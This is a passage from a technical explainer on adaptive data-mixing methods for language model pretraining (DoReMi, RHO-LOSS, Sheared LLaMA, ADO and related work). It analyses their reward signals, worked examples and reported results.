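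On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the model scored 28.4%, against 27.5% with the Pile's weights and 27.9% with the recalculated DoReMi weights. The test has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. All these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test provides only weak evidence that a model learned more from one mixture than another.

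The perplexity result is firmer, but the measure favors any mixture that is close to uniform, because the team averaged over the 22 sources without weighting them by size. The Enron emails therefore counted as much as Pile-CC. The team did not compare against a uniform mixture, which would serve much the same goal without using the losses.

Jiang and colleagues compared Online Data Mixing with the natural mixture, which samples each source in proportion to its size, when they trained models with 124 million parameters on the Pile. Averaged over seven tests of language understanding and reasoning, the natural mixture scored 46.3%, slightly better than Online Data Mixing at 46.1%. The uniform mixture scored 45.7% and the Pile's weights 45.4%. The controller's small lead over the uniform mixture may not last in longer runs if the controller really does tend towards equal shares. With 1.3 billion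 parameters and about 125 billion tokens, the uniform mixture scored 55.7%, against 58.5% for the natural one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the uniform mixture was competitive in the small runs because they were too short to repeat the small sources extensively.

Jiang and colleagues point out that, in the original experiment, the controller had a higher loss on GitHub code than the other methods did. Both explanations fit this result. A controller that follows the loss would neglect code because its loss is low compared with other sources, and one that drifts towards uniform would cut GitHub from 7.6% of training to 4.5%.

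Albalak and colleagues also found that their model did poorly on Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, both collections of web pages. This suggests that the controller drifted toward equal shares, which would cut Pile-CC from 18.1% to 4.5% and OpenWebText2 from 10.0% to 4.5%. A controller attracted by high losses should have favoured such varied text over code.

Jiang and colleagues found the same weakness on code in their small models. Online Data Mixing reached a validation loss of 1.54 on GitHub, compared with 1.40 for their own controller, ADO, which uses how fast the loss falls. The corresponding perplexities are 4.7 and 4.1, a gap of 15%. This gap barely shows in an unweighted average over 22 sources, because 0.6 perplexity points on one source add less than 0.03 to the average.

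The gap between ADO and Online Data Mixing may not come entirely from the choice of signal. ADO also multiplies its preferences by each source's natural share, which is 12.3% for GitHub, while Online Data Mixing starts GitHub at the Pile's 7.6% and does not multiply by a fixed share afterwards. A fair test of the signal would keep Online Data Mixing's Exp3 algorithm, exploration and starting weights, and replace only the reward, for example with an estimate of the reducible loss.

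## Using the loss above a reference model

Developers can remove the entropy floor from a source's loss without knowing how high the floor is. They train a reference model and subtract its loss from the loss of the model in training on the same text, which gives the *excess loss*. Both models have a high loss on random identifiers, so the excess loss there is small.

### What the subtraction removes

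Both models face the same text, so the entropy $H$ is the same for both and only their divergences $D$ differ:

$$\text{excess loss} = (H + D_{\text{model}}) - (H + D_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{ref}}$$

Subtracting the reference model's loss cancels the floor, but it also subtracts the reference model's own divergence, which reflects what that model failed to learn. The result equals the reducible loss only if the reference model is perfect. The table adds invented reference losses to the earlier example.

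| Source | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.80 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Code | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Log files | 5.00 | 4.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The log files now correctly rank last, but code ranks ahead of web text even though web text has more reducible loss. The reference model's own loss could still fall by 0.40 nats on web text but only 0.20 on code, so subtracting it underestimates the reducible loss more for web text.

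A weak reference model makes this error larger on every source that takes capacity to predict. Training the reference model on too little data from one source makes the error larger on that source. If the reference model had seen almost no code, its loss on code might be 1.18, which would leave an excess loss of 0.02. The controller would then keep code's share of the training data small because its share of the reference mixture was small.

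The excess can also be larger than what is left to learn. If the reference model had memorised the identifiers and reached a loss of 3.00 on them, the excess on the log files would be 2.00 nats with only 0.05 left to learn. A reference model much larger than the model in training also inflates the excess, because the smaller model may lack the capacity to match it.

### How DoReMi works

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses the excess loss of a small trial model to choose a fixed mixture for a large model. The controller runs only while the trial model trains.

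1. Train a reference model. In the main experiment it had 280 million parameters and trained for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, on the Pile's default mixture.
2. Train a trial model of the same size, starting from equal source weights. Each batch samples all sources equally. For every token, subtract the reference model's loss from the trial model's loss and set negative results to zero. The average over a source's tokens is its clipped excess loss $\lambda_i$.
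3. Update each source's weight $\alpha_i$, with a step size $\eta$ of 1:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}$$

After updating the source weights, the method blends in 0.1% of the uniform mixture so that no weight reaches zero. It then multiplies each source's excess loss by its new weight and updates the trial model. When the trial run ends, the method averages the weights over all its steps. The large model is then trained in the ordinary way, with these averages as its sampling weights.

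Steps 2 and 3 are a form of *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, whereas group DRO lowers the loss on whichever group is currently worst. It suits cases where the model may later meet any mixture of the groups. DoReMi applies it to excess loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right]$$

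Here $\theta$ are the trial model's parameters. For a fixed model, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the source with the highest excess loss. The exponential update moves the weights gradually towards that extreme, while training lowers the excess loss on the sources that have gained weight.

*RoME* (2025) uses group DRO on raw losses to train a model that predicts solutions to mathematical optimisation problems. Using raw losses has the weakness described in the previous section, because one update from equal weights gives the log files the same 88% of the weight. With the excess losses in the table, one update from equal weights gives web text 33%, code 37% and the log files 30%. After ten updates, if the losses don't change, the weights are 24%, 66% and 10%.

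In this example, the weights average 29%, 52% and 19% over the ten updates, so the average still partly reflects the early, nearly equal weights. Xie and colleagues saw some sources start with very high weights and lose them within 50,000 steps. They point out that a shorter run would have given those sources a larger share of the final mixture.

The worked example subtracts average losses, but DoReMi clips each token's excess loss at zero before averaging, which can reintroduce noise. Suppose the trial model's loss is 0.31 nats higher than the reference model's on half the identifier tokens and 0.29 nats lower on the other half. The true average excess is 0.01, as in the table, but the clipped average is 0.155. Clipping therefore gives more weight to sources where the two models' losses differ most from token to token, even if neither model is better overall.

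Xie and colleagues clip the excess loss at zero because, they say, the group DRO optimiser needs a non-negative loss. The weight update would work with negative values, since adding the same constant to every source's excess leaves the normalised weights unchanged. *ProMix* (2026), a successor for robot training data, allows negative excess. It also adds an entropy term to keep every source in the mixture, since its weights would otherwise collapse onto the sources with the largest excess.

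Re-Mix, another version for robot data, takes smaller steps. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) used it as a baseline, with a step size of 0.2 and a uniform share of 5%. Ten updates at that step size would move the example only to 33%, 40% and 27%, before the uniform share is blended in. The paper also kept the reference model with the lowest validation loss, which guards against using one that has memorised its training data.

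### What DoReMi achieved

Xie and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the Pile. DoReMi's weights raised average accuracy on five tasks from 20.0% to 26.6% (6.5 percentage points before rounding). The baseline trained for 200,000 steps, and the DoReMi model passed its final accuracy after 75,000, which the team reports as 2.6 times faster. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. Zhang says DoReMi takes three times the compute of ordinary training, but that is true only if all three models are the same size.

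The new mixture raised the share of the web crawl Pile-CC from 11% to 61%. The 11% baseline differs from the 18.1% given earlier because the team counted shares with its own tokenizer. Scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, Stack Exchange from 9.3% to 1.5% and GitHub from 4.3% to 1.8%. YouTube subtitles, though only 0.4% of the reference mixture, rose to 5.0%.

Four of the five tasks were question answering, and the fifth asked for the last word of a passage. None tested programming or mathematics, where a mixture with so little code and so few papers might do worst, though the reported held-out loss fell on all 22 sources, including GitHub and arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable sources need few examples because they are easy to learn, and that very random ones need few because a model's initial, nearly uniform predictions already suit them. They think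 extra training on the sources in between helps on all sources.

The DoReMi paper illustrates the first two points with a toy problem with three tokens and three sources. One source always produces the same token, one produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one is uniformly random. DoReMi gave the sources weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0, and the resulting model did better on all three than a model trained with equal sampling. The random source needed no data because the model started with uniform predictions, which were already correct for that source. Log files are a harder case because a model has to learn their format before only randomness remains.

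The losses behind the 22-source claim look oddly similar. With the Pile's default weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss was between 1.58 and 1.71 nats on every source. Sources as different as code, web pages and generated mathematics should differ far more. The team packed documents from several sources into one sequence, and a labelling error at that stage could have mixed losses from different sources into each average, but this is a guess. The accuracy gain doesn't depend on these figures.

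Subtracting the reference model's loss from the trial model's loss mattered. In a test with models of 280 million parameters, the Pile's weights gave an average loss of 2.32 nats and DoReMi's gave 2.13. The average rose to 2.62 when the controller used only the trial model's loss, and to 4.18 when it used only the reference model's loss and favoured the easiest sources. Neither mixture beat the Pile's weights on any source.

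### Sensitivity to the trial model, the reference and the tokenizer

The gain from DoReMi's weights depended strongly on the size of the trial model.

| Trial model | Accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| None (the Pile's weights) | 20.0% |
| 70 million parameters | 21.1% |
| 150 million | 22.5% |
| 280 million | 26.6% |
| 1 billion | 22.4% |

Xie and colleagues interpret this as robustness because every version beat the baseline. But three of the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points, so only one trial size produced the headline result. The chosen mixtures also differed. The mixture from the trial model with 1 billion parameters was only 12% Pile-CC and 33% OpenWebText2, another web collection. The team suggests there may be several local optima.

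That larger trial model had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. Trial models with 510 and 760 million parameters did no better. The team suspects this is because the trial run applied the source weights as loss coefficients. A source with a weight of 61% still supplied only one twenty-second of the text, so the model made larger updates from the same few examples instead of training on more examples from that source. Even so, an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture beat its baseline on 19 of the 22 sources.

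The results also depended on the mixture used to train the reference model. On the GLaM dataset, which has eight sources, Xie and colleagues first trained the reference model on a uniform mixture. The resulting source weights gave about the same accuracy as uniform sampling. They then used those weights to sample the data for a new reference model and repeated the procedure. The weights from this second round matched the accuracy of a mixture that developers had tuned on some of the test tasks, and a third round changed almost nothing.

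Albalak and colleagues found that the published weights did not carry over to their set-up, which had a 50,000-token vocabulary instead of DoReMi's 256,000. Average test perplexity with those weights was 0.7% worse than with the Pile's weights. DoReMi's developers then supplied weights recomputed for the smaller vocabulary, which gave 2.6% better perplexity than the Pile's. On 17 of 22 sources, the recomputed mixture was neither the best nor the worst of the tested methods, as one would expect from a method that protects the worst case.

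Excess loss per token depends on how a tokenizer divides each source, so a new tokenizer could plausibly change the weights. But the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Trial models of different sizes produced very different mixtures, so some of the change may come from the new trial run. Either way, a team would take less risk by recomputing the weights than by copying published ones.

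*DataFlex* later replicates the method with its own implementation, because the original code could not be reproduced at the scale the team wanted. A 0.5-billion-parameter trial model set the mixture for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on SlimPajama. With 6 billion tokens, overall loss fell from 4.22 to 4.13 nats compared with the natural mixture, but loss on GitHub rose from 2.64 to 3.42, which more than doubles the perplexity. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange also got worse. With 30 billion tokens, all three improved and the overall gain shrank to 0.02 nats.

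Scores on the MMLU test rose by about half a point at both scales, but they stayed within one point of chance. The baseline figures also raise doubts, because the baseline's loss on GitHub was higher after 30 billion tokens (3.16) than after 6 billion (2.64), even though both runs used the same data proportions. The replication supports a small average gain at best, and it contradicts any general claim that DoReMi improves the loss on every source.

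Some successors try to make the weights steadier. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noisy source losses make DoReMi's weights oscillate when training makes one pass over the data, so reaching a stable mixture may require a large part of the corpus. Xie and colleagues' own weights settled after about 50,000 steps, or 26 billion tokens. Outliers also tend to dominate the worst case when one model is trained from several teacher models, so the controller in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses statistics that limit the effect of extreme values.

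### RHO-LOSS: the same subtraction for single examples

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) had already used a reference model to choose individual examples. Its method, *reducible holdout loss selection* (RHO-LOSS), draws a large batch, scores every example and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. The score is the current model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained on held-out data.

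The team derived this score from the goal of improving predictions on the held-out data. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the data seen so far, $z$ a candidate example and $L$ the loss, which is a negative log probability. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\text{held-out} \mid \mathcal{D}, z) = \underbrace{\log p(\text{held-out} \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{same for every } z} + L(z \mid \mathcal{D}) - L(z \mid \mathcal{D}, \text{held-out})$$

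An example therefore helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data helps to predict the example. The held-out data doesn't help to predict the label of a randomly mislabelled picture, so the picture scores near zero however high its loss. An example the model has already learned also scores low, because its current loss is low.

The exact formula would need a second model that trains on both sets and keeps learning during the run. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a small model trained once on the held-out data alone. In a test on handwritten digits, the ranking from this simpler version had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the closest approximation to the formula that was practical to compute. Yet on several image datasets, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized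 one. To reject noisy examples, a reference model only needs to have a high loss on them, and even a weak model does. Estimating how much remains to be learned from a whole source requires more accuracy.

The largest experiment used Clothing-1M, a million web images with many wrong labels. One type of network reached 69% accuracy after 2 passes over the data with RHO-LOSS, compared with 30 passes with random selection. Selection by loss alone reached at most 65%, and selection by the reference model's loss alone at most 48%, which parallels DoReMi's ablation. Averaged over several networks, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps. It reduced computation by a factor of only 2.7, by the team's count, because the model has to score ten candidates for every example it trains on.

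This extra compute is harder to justify in language modelling, where training is compute-intensive and wrong labels are not the main problem. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapted the method to that setting. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS on language models with and without counting the compute used for selection against the training budget. Xia and colleagues, whose controller is described next, cite that study for the conclusion that promised efficiency gains may not appear consistently.

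### Sheared LLaMA: reference losses from scaling laws

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) used excess loss to adjust the main model's data mixture during its own run, without a trial model. They cut the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters, then trained the smaller model on 50 billion tokens to restore its abilities. Under the original mixture, the smaller model recovered unevenly. Its loss on GitHub fell below that of a comparable model trained from scratch, while its loss on the web collection C4 remained well above that model's.

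No such comparable model existed, so the team predicted its losses. For each source, they measured the losses of the LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted

$$L(N) = C + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ a constant. This took less than four hours of graphics-processor time. For 1.3 billion parameters, the curves predicted 0.75 nats on GitHub and 2.13 on C4. Three measurements determine three unknowns exactly, so nothing is left over to check the fit, and the prediction extrapolates to a model five times smaller than any measured. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased.

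*Dynamic batch loading* measures the loss on 2 million held-out tokens per source every 400 steps. It subtracts each source's reference loss, which is a predicted value, from the measured loss and sets negative differences to zero. It then multiplies each sampling weight by *e* raised to the difference, as in DoReMi. Because it averages over tokens before clipping, positive and negative differences on individual tokens offset each other. The method is meant to bring every source to its reference loss at about the same time.

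The weights settled after about 30% of training. C4's share of the data rose from 15% to 49%, and the remaining gaps between the model's losses and the reference losses became nearly equal across sources. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored better on downstream tasks than one trained on the original mixture. Using the 7-billion-parameter model's own losses as the reference gave slightly worse results, which is consistent with the problem of a reference that the smaller model can't match.

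Code made up 0.8% of the data the controller chose for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.5% of the original mixture. With five attempts per problem, the model solved 9.2% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 14.6% for Pythia-2.8B and 20.1% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of code in training. Once the loss on GitHub was at or below its reference, the rule would not increase the share of code, even if the model could have learned more from it.

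## Using how fast the loss falls

A controller can remove the entropy floor without a reference model by comparing the model's current loss with its own earlier loss. Updating the model doesn't change the floor, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, as it does in the excess loss. The fall in loss therefore equals the fall in the model's divergence from the text.

In the invented example, the loss on log files stays near 5.00 nats however long the model trains on fresh ones. A reward for falling loss therefore drops to about zero on that source, which avoids the noisy-TV problem. But a loss can stop falling before it reaches its floor, and it can fall without the model learning anything new.

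### Rewarding improvement instead of error

The idea is older than language models. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on artificial curiosity and mention later uses in robots that learn to handle objects and in software that teaches primary school pupils. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, attribute its usual name, *learning progress*, to a 2007 paper on self-motivated robots by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner.

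In both 2017 papers, the controller uses the reward to choose training tasks. The networks were LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and the tasks were artificial. Still, a task in these experiments corresponds closely to a source, because the controller picks one, the network trains on it, and the controller measures how much the network improved.

### Prediction gain

Graves and colleagues measure the loss on a batch $x$, train on that batch, and measure the loss on it again. They call the difference *prediction gain*:

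$$\text{PG} = L(x, \theta) - L(x, \theta')$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the update. The second measurement takes one extra pass through the model. A bandit algorithm related to Exp3 uses the gain, divided by the time the batch took, as its reward.

This measure is biased towards noise. Suppose a model correctly gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads. One toss lands heads, and the update raises the model's probability of heads to 0.51. The loss on that toss falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, a gain of 0.02. Tails would have produced the same gain by moving the model the other way. But the expected loss on the next toss has risen slightly, because the true probability is still 0.5.

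The general result follows from the gradient $g$, the direction in parameter space along which the loss on a batch rises fastest. If a small update of size $\eta$ moves the parameters against $g$, the loss on the same batch falls by about $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$. On average over batches this is

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\eta\, \lVert \mathbb{E}\, g \rVert^2}_{\text{progress on the source}} + \underbrace{\eta\, \mathrm{Var}(g)}_{\text{disagreement between batches}}$$

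Only the first term measures learning that carries over to other text from the source. In the coin example, the gradients of heads and tails cancel, so the first term is zero and the whole reward comes from the second term.

*Self-prediction gain* removes this bias by measuring the fall in loss on a second batch from the same source. Its readings are noisier because the second batch may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the first.

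One of the experiments directly tests whether such signals steer training towards structure rather than noise. Graves and colleagues built 11 statistical models of the King James Bible, which predicted each character from the zero to ten characters before it, and generated a million characters from each model. The texts ranged from nearly random letters to something close to English. A controller that follows raw loss would favour the random letters. Controllers using the loss-based gains moved towards the structured text, though slowly and with less certainty than those using another family of signals, which measured how much information the network's parameters had absorbed.

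The second experiment had 169 versions of a copying task, with sequences of 1 to 13 items to be repeated 1 to 13 times. Training only on the hardest version failed completely. Choosing tasks by prediction gain or self-prediction gain led to somewhat faster learning than uniform sampling. Using the squared size of the gradient, an approximation that takes less compute, did much worse than uniform sampling.

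On 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain, though biased, clearly beat uniform sampling in speed and in the number of tasks solved, while self-prediction gain helped less. One possible reason is that the tasks did not differ much in noise, in which case the bias would do little harm and prediction gain's steadier readings would help. Assuming similar noise levels would be risky in a corpus with web text, code and log files.

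Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect that gradients from the tasks with the fastest progress dominate training anyway, so that uniform sampling already acts as a kind of curriculum.

### The slope of the learning curve

Measurements from single updates are noisy, so one version of Matiisen and colleagues' controller fits a straight line through the last few scores on each task and uses the slope as the reward. The scores were accuracies or game rewards, but the rule works the same way for loss with the sign reversed.

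Ideally, the controller starts with uniform sampling, moves to the first task that improves, and switches to the next one when that task's score curve flattens. Once all the curves are flat, it returns to uniform sampling. In practice, the network forgets earlier tasks while it trains on later ones, so the controller uses the absolute value of the slope to give tasks with falling scores more practice too.

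The team taught a network to add decimal numbers of up to nine digits. When difficulty was measured only by the length of the longer number, the versions of the controller that used absolute slopes beat the best manual curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the manual curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. In Minecraft mazes, the controller did about as well as a manual curriculum, while an agent that trained only on the final maze made no progress. Each result is an average of only three runs.

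*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) later reported a method that needed significantly less training on the addition task than the slope rule. In a set of harder mazes, an agent trained with a slope rule never received a positive reward on any task. The slope is zero both when an agent has finished learning a task and when it hasn't started, so a controller can't tell the two apart from the slope alone.

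### Adaptive Data Optimization

Jiang and colleagues developed Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which applies the slope rule to the pretraining of language models. To check whether the order of training data can matter, they first searched for the order of examples that made the loss fall fastest in two very small models. Over 50 repetitions, the orders they found gave a much lower test loss than random ones. The search took far more computation than the training itself, so ADO uses an estimate that takes little computation.

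The controller works as follows.

1. Train on the natural mixture for the first 5,000 steps and record each source's training loss.
2. Fit a curve to the losses of each source $k$, and refit it every 1,000 steps:

$$\hat L_k(n) = \varepsilon_k + \beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples the run has processed from all sources, $\varepsilon_k$ is the estimated floor, and $\alpha_k$ is the speed at which the loss approaches that floor.

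3. Take the slope of the curve. Since $\beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}$ equals the loss minus the floor, the derivative simplifies:

$$-\frac{d\hat L_k}{dn} = \frac{\alpha_k \beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\,\alpha_k\,(\hat L_k - \varepsilon_k)$$

The expected fall per sample is thus the speed times the reducible loss, divided by $n$. Because $1/n$ is the same for every source, it cancels when the controller turns slopes into shares.

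4. Multiply the slope by the source's natural share $\mu_k$ and by a credit score $\lambda_k$. The results, scaled to add up to one, are the preferred shares $\rho_k$:

$$\rho_k \propto \mu_k\, \lambda_k\, \alpha_k\, (\hat L_k - \varepsilon_k)$$

The credit score is the square root of the source's recent share of training. It is meant to withhold credit from a source whose loss falls even though the run has hardly sampled it.

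5. Set the actual sampling weights to 10% of the current preference plus 90% of the average of all preferences so far.
6. Raise any weight below 1% to 1%.

The table applies step 3 to the invented example, with equal natural shares and equal credit.

| Source | Reducible loss | Speed α | α × reducible loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Code | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 59% |
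| Log files | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 4% |

Weights proportional to reducible loss alone gave web text 53% and code 42%. Code now gets the largest weight because its loss falls faster, even though the model has less left to learn from it.

The fit minimises the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, while limiting the influence of outliers. It skips the first 500 steps and then uses every tenth step. The paper also gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the natural logarithm of the floor, which would put every floor at about 1.65 nats or higher. This must be a misprint, or close to one, because ADO's own validation loss on GitHub was 1.40 in the small model, and four of the six starting values for the fit lie below the bound. The bound is worth checking when rebuilding the controller from the paper, since a floor above the loss would make GitHub's reducible loss negative.

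### How the credit score amplifies differences

The credit score and the sampling weights depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss the result of this feedback loop, but it can be calculated from their formulas.

Let $c_k$ be everything in step 4 except the credit. If $c_k$ stays constant, the weights $\pi_k$ settle where they reproduce themselves:

$$\pi_k \propto c_k \sqrt{\pi_k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_k \propto c_k^2$$

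The controller in effect squares each source's share and rescales the results to sum to 100%. In the example, the shares would move from 37%, 59% and 4% to about 28%, 71% and the 1% minimum. In a real run the slopes keep changing, so the weights would keep adjusting toward a changing target.

The loop squares the natural shares too. If all 22 sources of the Pile had the same slope, the losses would give no reason to prefer any of them, but the web crawl Pile-CC would still rise from its natural 18% to about 29%, and 13 of the sources would end up at the minimum share. In the actual runs, Pile-CC got the largest share at both model sizes. Some of that may come from the credit loop rather than from anything the controller measured about learning.

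For very small sources, the 1% minimum matters more than their losses. The Enron emails make up 0.1% of the natural mixture, so the minimum makes the run go through them ten times as often.

ADO's credit score uses a square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. An ablation with models of 124 million parameters varied this exponent. Average accuracy over seven tests was 46.3% with an exponent of 0.1, 46.2% with 0.3, 47.0% with 0.5 and 46.5% with 1, compared with 46.3% for the natural mixture. So most of ADO's advantage at this size depends on one choice of exponent in a heuristic, or on chance.

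### What ADO achieved

The main comparison used models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 125 billion tokens of the Pile.

| Mixture | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|
| ADO | 59.0% |
| Natural | 58.5% |
| DoReMi's weights | 57.5% |
| Uniform | 55.7% |

ADO did better than the natural mixture on four tests and worse on three. Its largest gain was 1.8 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and its largest loss was 1.1 points on science questions. Jiang and colleagues published one score per mixture and test, without repeated runs, so ADO's half-point lead over the natural mixture could be partly luck. At 124 million parameters, the lead was 0.7 points.

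On held-out text from the Pile, the natural mixture had a slightly lower loss than ADO, which is unsurprising because that mixture has the same proportions as the validation set. ADO had the lower loss on SlimPajama and on a sample of FineWeb, which are both more strictly filtered than the Pile. Jiang and colleagues speculate that favouring learnable data leads the controller to higher-quality text.

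A simpler explanation is that ADO trained the model on more web text, which should make it better at predicting web text. ADO increased the shares of Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, the Pile's two large web collections, and FineWeb and most of SlimPajama also consist of web pages. Training on a fixed mixture with ADO's average shares would help to separate the two explanations.

The schedules also differed between model sizes. In the small model, GitHub's share was higher at first and later declined. In the large one, it dropped quickly and then rose slowly until the end of training. For much of the large run, a schedule copied from a small trial run would have lowered the share of code while the large model's own schedule raised it.

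### A falling learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. At a high learning rate, large updates keep the parameters from settling near a good solution. As the updates shrink, the parameters settle and the loss falls faster on all sources at once. Jiang and colleagues saw this effect in their fits, which overestimated the final loss on every source in the Pile.

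The drop would leave the shares unchanged if it steepened every slope by the same factor, but it pulls them closer together if it adds a similar amount to each slope. Adding 0.10 to each product in the table gives 0.20, 0.26 and 0.11, and the shares become 35%, 46% and 19%. The log files would then receive almost five times as much data at the end of the run, when wasting data hurts the model most.

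A controller that fits a line through recent losses would react to this at once. ADO reacts more slowly because it fits the whole history of the run. At step 50,000, the most recent 1,000 steps supply only about 2% of the points. Jiang and colleagues suggest building the learning-rate schedule into the curve, which would also let the controller react faster without counting the schedule's effect on the loss as learning.

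### Uncertain floors early in a run

Early in a run, very different floors can fit the same losses. Consider two curves for one source, with $x$ as the fraction of the first 5,000 steps:

$$2.30 + 1.00\,x^{-0.3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.60 + 1.70\,x^{-0.2}$$

Between steps 500 and 5,000, both curves fall from about 4.30 to 3.30 nats and never differ by more than about 0.03. Loss readings from a small source vary by much more than that. Yet the reducible loss is 1.00 nats under one curve and 1.70 under the other.

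The slope, which is speed times reducible loss, is less sensitive to this error than either factor is. It is 0.30 for the first curve and 0.34 for the second. These values are close because the higher estimate of reducible loss comes with a lower estimate of speed. That supports the view of Jiang and colleagues that the fit only needs to be accurate over a short stretch, though the two curves differ by 0.14 nats by step 60,000. The fitted floors aren't reliable facts about the data, and a controller that used reducible loss without speed would be subject to the whole error.

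### Forgetting that looks like progress

Suppose a run alternates between long stretches of web text and short stretches of code. The loss on code rises from 1.20 to 1.30 during each stretch of web text and falls back to 1.20 during the next stretch of code. A controller that measures the loss on code only while the run trains on code records 0.10 nats of progress each time. After ten rounds it has recorded 1.00 nat of progress, although the loss on code could have fallen by only 0.40 nats in total. As with memorisation, the falls in loss have not made the model lastingly better at code.

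Matiisen and colleagues avoid the error in one version of their reward, which compares each score with the one from the last time the network practised the task. The drop in score from forgetting and the rise from relearning then cancel. Their use of absolute slopes brings the problem back in another form, because the controller favours a task both when its score falls and when it recovers. They accept this because the network needs some practice to retain what it has learned. Absolute slopes improved almost all versions of their controller.

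ADO has the opposite weakness. Its fitted curves can only fall, because the software keeps both $\beta$ and $\alpha$ positive. When the loss on a source rises, the closest curve it can fit has almost no slope, so the controller reduces the source's share just when the model needs more training on it.

The average loss can also hide forgetting. *LMEnt* (2025), a project that links facts in the training text to what a model knows, compares a model at points 20,000 steps apart. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that came up more than a thousand times in such an interval and newly learned 8% of those that came up ten times or fewer. If this learning and forgetting balance within a source, its loss looks flat although the model's knowledge is still changing. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, so a controller shouldn't attribute every late improvement to the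 learning rate.

### Plateaus before a sudden gain

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the clearest examples of learning after a long flat stretch. In its small experiments, networks learned artificial tasks from small sets of examples. Some first fitted their training examples while staying at chance level on new ones, then generalised perfectly after much more training on the same data. During the flat stretch, a controller would have measured a training loss with little room left to fall and no improvement on held-out examples.

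How far this applies to ordinary training is less clear. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, but also eliminated it on the original kind of task. They explain it by a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the overall size of the network's parameters. Grokking also requires many passes over a small dataset, while a large pretraining run goes through most of its text once or a few times.

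A plateau can also occur without repetition. Barak (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied networks that learn a parity, which means telling whether an odd number of certain bits in the input string are ones. Knowing all but one of those bits doesn't help in predicting the answer, because the last bit can always flip it. The loss therefore stays flat and then drops abruptly. A mathematical analysis showed that training had been strengthening the correct solution all along with no visible effect on loss or error, so no rule based on the loss could have detected that progress.

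Language models show a similar pattern when they learn facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes three phases. A model first learns which answers are common overall, such as which birthplaces occur often. Its loss on the facts then plateaus while the network forms the internal connections it later uses for recall. Finally, it learns which answer belongs to which person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

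### When the share itself decides whether the model learns

These plateaus end if training continues, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found others that are effectively permanent in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into educational web text. They then tested models by having them complete sentences about these people.

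With 320,000 biographies and a model of 70 million parameters, the results after 32 billion tokens were as follows.

| Share of biographies in training | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Gu and colleagues then extended the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still close to zero. As they lowered the share from 80%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion, but below 40% it grew much faster, at least exponentially by their estimate. The jump also appeared in the validation loss, so counting only exact answers didn't cause it.

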